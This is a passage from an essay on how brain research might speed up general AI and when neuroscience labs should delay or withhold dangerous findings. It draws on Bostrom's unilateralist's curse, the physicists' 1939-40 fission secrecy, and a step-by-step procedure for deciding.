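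| 5 | Cortical columns | Sample efficiency |
| 6 | Motor control | Motor control |

If current models keep improving until they reach general AI, a discovery can speed up progress only if developers can use it quickly. If general AI were three years away and a new learning rule took two years to perfect and scale up, the rule could bring it forward by at most a year. A method for consolidating memories could be in use within months. Discoveries about rewards come next because developers could add the rewards in post-training, where an intermediate signal of progress might help with long projects. Any speedup would probably be small, because the industry would succeed without help from the brain.

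If current models plateau, the leads become much longer, and even discoveries that are unlikely to transfer can have a large expected effect. A learning rule moves to first place because backpropagation might be part of what was holding AI back. Memory stays near the top because learning on the job is one of the abilities that language models most obviously lack. Cortical columns move up because a plateau would give companies a reason to try an entirely new kind of system, though the useful discovery might be a circuit without columns.

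Sample efficiency drops in the plateau ranking partly because most of its benefit would come from the learning rule if Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch. Someone who agrees with Zador that inheritance is important would rank it higher. Rewards also drop, because Byrnes expects the few drives that intelligence needs to be fairly easy to build.

The middle positions are little better than guesses. Motor control's last place in both rankings is more certain, because people with lifelong paralysis can do intellectual work. Motor control would move up only if Fellous and colleagues were right that intelligence requires a body and their definition of a body excluded an AI agent that acts through a computer.

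### When AI does the research

AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which could change both rankings and is one reason Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI. As they take over more experiments, the lead from many brain discoveries should shrink. Automated researchers are most useful where they can try an idea with little time or compute and measure how well it works. A company could have them test thousands of memory modules or learning rules on small networks without consulting a neuroscientist. If this cut the lead for a learning rule from 24 months to 6, and the lead for a memory method from 3 months to 1, the expected accelerations in the example would fall to 0.6 and 0.5 months. Rewards for long projects might keep more of their lead, because an automated researcher can't quickly check whether a reward produces good judgement over several years.

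The same AI systems could make brain discoveries more likely. AI already traces neurons for connectomes, and it could also propose hundreds of learning rules and test each against brain recordings. This would address Gershman's point that researchers need a theory before they look at the data, since the AI would supply the theories. AI could also extract new findings from data that neuroscientists published years ago and considered harmless. New experiments would speed up less, because mice would still need time to learn tasks.

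The shorter lead from a brain discovery will probably matter more than better decoding of brain data. An AI system that can invent a plausible learning rule and compare it with brain data can also test directly whether the rule works on language or mathematics, which is what an AI company wants to know. Brain data would then be most useful for choosing between rules that do equally well on small networks, since testing each in a full-scale training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could also be decisive if the cortex's learning rule were so different from existing methods that automated researchers, trained on human engineers' papers, rarely proposed anything like it.

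## When to withhold a result or change course

Most neuroscientists will never have to decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish. Most findings have no use in AI or would advance it by only a short time, so withholding them would achieve very little. The decision matters for the few findings that could bring general AI forward by a year or more. Deciding early is also easier, because researchers give up much less by choosing a different experiment than by keeping a finished result quiet.

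### Putting the safer discovery first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence when it arrived and what came before it (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*).

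Suppose neuroscientists are on course to discover the cortex's learning rule in 2032 and the source of human kindness in 2036. For four years, developers could build powerful brain-like systems without knowing how to make them care about people. If enough researchers switched from the first problem to the second, both discoveries might come in 2034, which would close the gap without banning either kind of research.

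Byrnes has applied this idea to neuroscience by rating research programmes out of five stars. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, last revised in January 2026, he gives five stars to working out human social instincts and minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms. He wants people to know, long before anyone can build brain-like AI, whether and how they can use it safely.

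Byrnes distinguishes between how the brain learns from reward and what it finds rewarding. A neuroscientist can study the first without knowing much about the second, since knowing that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks is enough to run an experiment. Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none that directly address what the reward function is. If so, neuroscience is on course to make the discoveries in the order he fears.

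Byrnes gives only three stars to checking whether his own theories about the brain are correct. He takes one off because he is confident that he is right, and another because parts of the work would come uncomfortably close to the learning algorithms. In the January revision he also added a programme on designing reward functions for AI, which he gives four stars, or five if it focuses on alignment.

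The ratings depend on Byrnes's theory of the brain. If the cortex uses a crude version of backpropagation, as Marblestone thinks possible, discovering its algorithm would do little to advance AI, and minus five is much too harsh. If social instincts turn out to be impossible to transfer to a machine, five is too generous. Byrnes also works on social instincts, so he has rated his own project highly. He hopes only to do better than chance when he predicts which technologies will help.

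Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield is built for defense, but it may make a country more willing to attack first. Bostrom's original paper recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI today would call developing it early protective. In neuroscience, people disagree in the same way about whether brain emulation is protective.

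This is a good reason to be careful with labels such as "safety research", but some findings are less ambiguous than others. Nielsen recommends reassessing a technology regularly and getting independent opinions from people with different backgrounds. A laboratory could do the same with its results.

### What a laboratory gains by waiting

When nobody is sure how dangerous a result is, the strongest reason to wait is that a laboratory can still publish later but can't undo publication. Waiting also gives safety researchers time.

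Withholding a result doesn't have to work forever to be worthwhile. Nielsen compares imperfect bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. If a laboratory delayed the spread of a powerful learning rule by 18 months by not publishing it, the delay would be worthwhile even if a company then found the rule.

Withholding a result can delay its spread for much less time than the laboratory hopes. A competitor may be running the same experiment, or a staff member may mention the result to a friend. Even announcing a remarkable learning rule without describing it would give away part of the secret, because engineers search harder once they know there is something to find.

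### The unilateralist's curse

The arithmetic is discouraging when several laboratories have the same result. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If it would in fact be harmful, and each person has a chance $p$ of wrongly thinking it is a good idea, the chance that at least one of $N$ people goes ahead is:

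$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose ten laboratories have found a dangerous learning rule, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging that it is safe to publish. The chance that all ten withhold it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one publishes. Even if no laboratory is greedy or reckless, the rule becomes public once the most optimistic one judges it safe.

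| Arrangement | Chance that the rule becomes public |
|---|---|
| All ten laboratories decide separately | 89% |
| One promises silence and nine decide separately | 87% |
| Five promise silence and five decide separately | 67% |
| All ten obey a majority vote | Less than 1% |

One laboratory withholding a result hardly changes the outcome, so a researcher may give up a major paper and achieve almost nothing. The laboratories would do far better to decide together. With a majority vote, at least six of them would have to make the same mistake for the group to decide wrongly. If the rule were harmless and each laboratory had an 80% chance of recognising this, a majority would still vote to publish about 97% of the time.

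The 89% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Neuroscientists read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they may make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of publication would be only 20%, and a vote wouldn't lower it. A group should therefore include people who don't think like neuroscientists, such as AI engineers.

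If the laboratories can't hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a researcher who wants to publish could imagine how the others would vote and act on that. She could also ask what she would think of the result if she knew she was the most optimistic person who had it, since that is when her choice makes a difference. In one of their models, where estimates of an action's value are often wrong, each of four people acting separately should go ahead only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral, while a person acting alone could go ahead with anything that looked better than neutral.

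Sharing information may also be difficult because a researcher who consults nine other laboratories may have to tell them what she has found, and some may not have found it yet. She could first ask how they would handle a result of a certain kind, without describing her own.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the published version of the paper, also recommends that people be less willing to act alone. Critics reply that science owes a lot to people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that the historical record doesn't clearly support them. Under their principle, Galileo would have had to stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, because the Church objected. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War,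 would probably have lost a vote on whether to leak them among officials with access.

These examples are a good argument against always deferring to one's colleagues, but a weaker one when the result is a powerful learning rule. Other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but nobody could withdraw an algorithm that AI companies were already using.

Ellsberg's case shows that it matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among people able to take an action leaves out everyone else the action would affect. It also leaves out people who avoided developing the ability because they thought it was dangerous. A vote among laboratories that study the cortex's learning rule would exclude patients, as well as neuroscientists who had changed fields after reading Byrnes.

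### The physicists' secret

Physicists faced a similar decision in 1939, when they realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what they did from letters, telegrams and interviews.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. He patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries, and he predicted that action would seem premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his scheme for a chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. Some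 also suspected him of wanting money.

After news of the discovery of fission reached New York in January 1939, Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction that might never happen and Szilard by assuming that it would.

The crucial question was whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was working on the same problem in Paris, that he might later send a telegram asking for secrecy. Weeks went by without one, so Joliot's team concluded that he had given up the idea, and they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Weart found that only one other group, Fermi and Szilard's at Columbia University, was doing anything similar, though Joliot's team believed that laboratories everywhere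 were racing to do the experiment.

Szilard's friends tried again at the end of March. They proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, so that everyone got credit for their discoveries, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. The American journal *Physical Review* was already holding the Columbia papers, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan despite his doubts.

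Joliot refused, and telegraphed that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science, and he expected others to publish if he didn't. He also needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made his discovery, so it seemed too late for secrecy. And as far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees without much influence at Columbia. Weart thinks he might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

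His team soon published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, defeating an agreement that several other teams were ready to keep. The true number of neutrons is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

### The graphite measurement

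The physicists had more success the following year. To build a reactor, they needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbed very few. Szilard asked them not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret.

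Later in 1940, German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart says that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

This is an impressive case for withholding, but it depended on luck. If the Germans had measured carbon correctly, Fermi's silence would have made no difference. His silence also kept the information from friends, since French and British scientists thought carbon was an unlikely choice too. A neuroscientist who withheld a finding from AI companies might also be keeping it from safety researchers.

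In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split. This was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. A few weeks later, two physicists in California, who had not seen the connection with fission, published an experiment that confirmed the first step of Turner's process. A neuroscientist who knows little about AI could make the same mistake with a finding about synapses.

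Protests about the California paper helped another physicist, Gregory Breit, organise a better system. He asked journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated the others among a few researchers. It planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors wouldn't lose credit. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published about fission, with no government involvement and more than a year before the United States entered the war.

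Breit's system dealt with both weaknesses of acting alone, because it covered nearly everyone in the country who might publish and let people with a wider view of the subject judge each paper. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who held back their work, because they needed publications more than established scientists did. Doctoral students in neuroscience have the same need today.

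### The warning about mirror life

In 2024, a group of biologists publicly called for a halt to work towards mirror life, which would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. They feared that mirror bacteria could spread uncontrollably because immune systems might not recognise them.

Nobody had created a mirror organism, so the biologists had no complete method to hide. They could explain the danger openly and urge others not to try to make one. Szilard had to persuade people to hide results they already had, and he couldn't explain why in public without drawing attention to the bomb.

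Neuroscientists could follow the biologists' example while the cortex's learning rule is still unknown. They could ask funders to support research on social instincts first, without revealing anything that would help an AI company. They would have more trouble agreeing on what to stop. It is clear whether someone is trying to make a mirror bacterium, but research on "the brain's learning algorithm" could include work on reading difficulties, addiction and recovery from strokes.

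### Why brain research is harder to keep quiet

In early 1939, only a few laboratories had the equipment and interest to count the neutrons from fission. One journal editor handled almost every important American physics paper, so Szilard's friends could reach other researchers through that editor. Today, thousands of laboratories study the brain, and they can post manuscripts online without asking an editor.

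The physicists also shared a fear of Nazi Germany. Szilard wanted to keep the secret from the Nazis, and even colleagues who opposed secrecy understood why. A neuroscientist who worries about general AI is worried partly about companies in her own country, some of which may fund her department or employ her former students. Her colleagues may think those companies do more good than harm.

Secrecy does more harm in neuroscience because it can delay medical treatments. Research on how the cortex changes with experience might help someone relearn to speak after a stroke, whereas doctors in 1940 had no use for a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs.

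Above all, neuroscientists have no agreed way to tell whether a finding is dangerous. The physicists disagreed about how many neutrons each fission released, but they knew to measure it, because a chain reaction could continue if each fission caused at least one more. No measurement of a mouse's cortex indicates that a finding would speed up general AI.

The nearest equivalent to Fermi's measurement would be a fair comparison between the new learning rule and backpropagation on networks of increasing size. But most neuroscientists don't run such comparisons, and a successful one would be valuable to an AI company, as Fermi's measurement was to anyone building a reactor. A laboratory that suspects it has found a powerful rule should therefore decide who will see the results before running the comparison.

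### Arguments for publishing anyway

The most serious objection to withholding results is that it harms patients. Publishing a useful finding about depression two years late would certainly harm people who are ill now, and it might not reduce the risk from AI. This is a strong argument for publishing most brain research, but it is weaker when doctors and AI engineers need different parts of a result. For example, a psychiatrist may need to know which receptor a drug should target, while an engineer wants the formula for how connections between neurons change.

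Safety researchers also need to know how general AI will work. Some alignment researchers doubt that anyone can make it safe without that knowledge, and they point out that research that avoided real AI systems has not solved the problem. Byrnes answers that people already know enough about the brain's algorithms to make progress on alignment, and that more details about the cortex would hardly help. He may be right about the broad design, but a safety test for a particular system usually depends on its details. This need for detail is a better argument for sharing a result with selected safety researchers than for publishing it.

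Another objection is that secrecy favours companies. If university scientists stay quiet while firms continue their research, the firms will control the most powerful methods and outsiders will be unable to check their claims. Publishing gives universities and smaller firms a chance to compete. However, the largest companies would get the method too, and if it needed a lot of computing power, publishing it might do little to reduce their advantage.

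Astera also defends openness more generally. McCaleb writes that distributed work across the field advances general AI better than "locking insights away". This is plausible if he means speed, since many laboratories will find more uses for an idea than one will. But people who want to withhold results think fast progress is the problem, so they could accept his claim and see it as a reason to withhold them. To persuade them, he would need to argue that openness helps safety more than it helps capability.

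Dileep George, who leads Astera's AI research, has suggested that AI will develop gradually and people will notice problems and adapt. If he is right, there is less need to delay anything. Byrnes replies that obvious problems often go unsolved for a long time because people disagree about the facts or profit from the status quo. He has urged George to work on alignment first and return to the cortex's algorithm afterwards. They disagree partly about speed. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from a laboratory curiosity to superhuman ability within a few years, and adaptation is much less likely to work at that pace than if the improvement took decades.

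Today's language models might reach general AI within three years without new discoveries about the brain. In that case, withholding a finding about the cortex would deprive patients of some benefit and protect nobody. People who think this is likely should publish almost everything, while those who expect the models to plateau have more reason to withhold results.

### A procedure for deciding

A laboratory can combine these considerations in six steps. The time limits are rough judgements, and a more cautious laboratory could shorten them.

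1. Describe the result as an engineer would use it. If it wouldn't remove a limit on today's AI, publish it.
2. Ask whether it runs on existing chips and fits existing models. If it does, there will be little time to react.
3. Estimate how soon AI researchers would find it unaided. If the answer is a few months, publish. If it is a year or more, continue.
4. List who would benefit from publication, including patients and safety researchers, and work out which parts of the result they need.
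5. Consult a few people outside the laboratory, including an AI engineer, an alignment researcher and a doctor. Find out discreetly whether anyone else has the result.
6. Choose the mildest restriction that protects the dangerous part, and set a date to reconsider it.

The last step matters because results tend to stay secret after the reasons for withholding them no longer apply. If a company publishes the same method, or safety researchers find a way to make it safe, the laboratory should release its result.

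There are many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes openness as a continuum, drawing on biologists' experience with research that people could misuse. It suggests, among other things, controlled access, which means sharing the work only with trusted researchers or organisations that accept certain terms.

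| Option | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The result adds little to AI, or others will soon have it | Nobody can undo it |
| Delay publication | The lead is long and safety researchers can use the time | A rival may publish first |
| Leave out code or key details | Patients need the finding but not the algorithm | Engineers may fill the gap |
| Share it privately | Safety researchers or doctors need the details | More people can leak it |
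| Change the question or employer | The project's main goal is the dangerous part | Someone else may continue the work |

Describing a learning rule without releasing its code gives less protection than it seems to, because the rule may be only a few lines long and a competent engineer could write the program from a clear description. Withholding the code for a complicated system would delay replication for much longer.

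Each additional person consulted in private raises the chance of a leak. If ten people know a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it within a year, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Two or three well-chosen advisers are therefore safer than a large committee, although a small group is more likely to share the same blind spots.

Authors can delay publication without giving up credit. A modern version of Breit's promise would be to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the manuscript, a short code calculated from its text. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but the authors can later use it to prove they had the result when they published it.

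Some researchers don't have the right to make these choices. Astera's staff must publish their work unless they obtain an exception, and many universities and funders have open-access rules. It is best to ask about exceptions before accepting a job or grant, before there is a result to disagree over.

### Changing the question or the job

A neuroscientist who already studies reward may find it fairly easy to change course. She could keep her animals, electrodes and statistical methods, and ask what makes the hypothalamus send a reward signal instead of how the striatum learns from it. In Byrnes's ranking, she would be moving from a programme with minus five stars to one with five.

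Byrnes knew almost no neuroscience as recently as 2019, when he was a physicist who wrote about AI safety in his spare time. His career suggests that people can change fields, but much of his work is reading papers and building theories. Running an experiment on the hypothalamus requires a laboratory and funding.

Little money goes to technical alignment research that isn't about language models. Byrnes cites an estimate, using data up to 2024, that the world spent about $150 million a year on AI safety, and he thinks well under 1% of that, or less than $1.5 million a year, went to such research. Astera and Flourish could together spend that much in about two days. Byrnes also says the field is small but has room for more people, and that those with good ideas have a decent chance of finding funding.

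He also warns against choosing a project that half satisfies a conventional funder and half helps safety. He looked for such compromises early on, and he now thinks blogging in the time left over from a full-time job and two young children was more useful than the best of them would have been. This advice may not suit an experimentalist, who can't record neurons at home. An ordinary medical grant to study the hypothalamus could pay for nearly the same experiments that an alignment researcher would want.

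Leaving an employer is a bigger step. It makes most sense when the employer's main purpose is to find the brain's core algorithm and it has no plan for what to do afterwards. A researcher's departure could slow the project if she has rare skills, but would change very little if she is easy to replace. In either case, she would lose her influence over what the laboratory publishes. If she expects to be present when that decision is made, she may do more good by staying, as long as her colleagues would listen to her and her own work isn't what makes the discovery possible.

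### Three invented results

The procedure is easier to judge with specific cases. Suppose one laboratory finds a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes affectionate contact rewarding, another maps all the wiring of a mouse's cortex, and a third finds a learning rule that lets a network reach the same performance with a hundredth of the usual training data.

| Question | Circuit for affection | Map of mouse cortex | Learning rule |
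|---|---|---|---|
| Does it remove a limit on today's AI? | Probably not | Not by itself | Yes, where examples are scarce |
| Does it run on existing chips? | Yes, as a reward function | A map isn't an algorithm | Yes, in this example |
| Does it fit existing models? | Yes, in post-training | No | Yes, with retraining |
| How soon would AI researchers find it? | Late, because few are looking | They would have little reason to make one | Perhaps not for years |
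| Safety benefit | Potentially high | Small | Small at first |
| Medical benefit | Moderate | High | Uncertain |
| Decision | Publish | Publish most of it | Withhold and consult |

The laboratory with the circuit for affection should publish in full as soon as it has checked that the reward doesn't also help a network learn unrelated skills. The finding could help alignment researchers design better rewards, and they will need time to find out whether the circuit works the same way in people. If the reward did help with unrelated skills, the laboratory would have to treat the finding more like a learning rule.

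A company could still misuse the circuit by building a product that seems devoted to its customers to sell them things. But companies can already train language models to sound affectionate, so withholding the circuit would do little to prevent this. It would also deprive safety researchers of knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere.

Whether to publish the map of the cortex is a closer decision, but the laboratory should publish it. Medical researchers could use the wiring immediately, and AI engineers would learn little from it about the learning rule.

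The laboratory should be more careful if it also has recordings of the same neurons before and after the mice learned a task, because an engineer could use these to test theories about the learning rule. The laboratory could give medical researchers controlled access to the recordings for a year or two, on condition that they don't share them. This would inconvenience some researchers, but withholding the whole map would deny data to more of the doctors and scientists trying to help patients.

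The learning rule is the only result the laboratory should keep secret, if the claim is true. The danger would be greatest in long projects, where a system that once needed a thousand examples might need only ten.

The laboratory should first check for mistakes. A few private tests on networks of increasing size would show whether the hundredfold saving shrinks as networks grow. If it fell to tenfold at the second size and twofold at the third, the rule would probably be safe to publish as an interesting finding about the brain.

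If the advantage held, the researchers should stop testing, leave the rule out of talks and grant applications, and consult two or three outsiders, such as an alignment researcher and a government body that evaluates AI models. These outsiders would have less to gain from using the rule than an AI company would. The researchers shouldn't take the rule to a single AI company for advice, because that company would gain a large lead over its rivals and the public couldn't know why.

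The researchers could still publish some of the biology. If they had found that a certain kind of synapse works abnormally in a disease, they could describe the abnormality without giving the formula that made their network efficient. They should also ask an AI engineer to read the paper before they publish it, since the physicists in California had no idea what they were revealing.

They would then have to plan for someone else finding the rule. They could prepare a description of how systems that use it go wrong, along with any safety tests they had designed, and agree on who would release these and when. If another laboratory published the rule, withholding it would no longer protect anyone, and the first laboratory could at least help safety researchers catch up.
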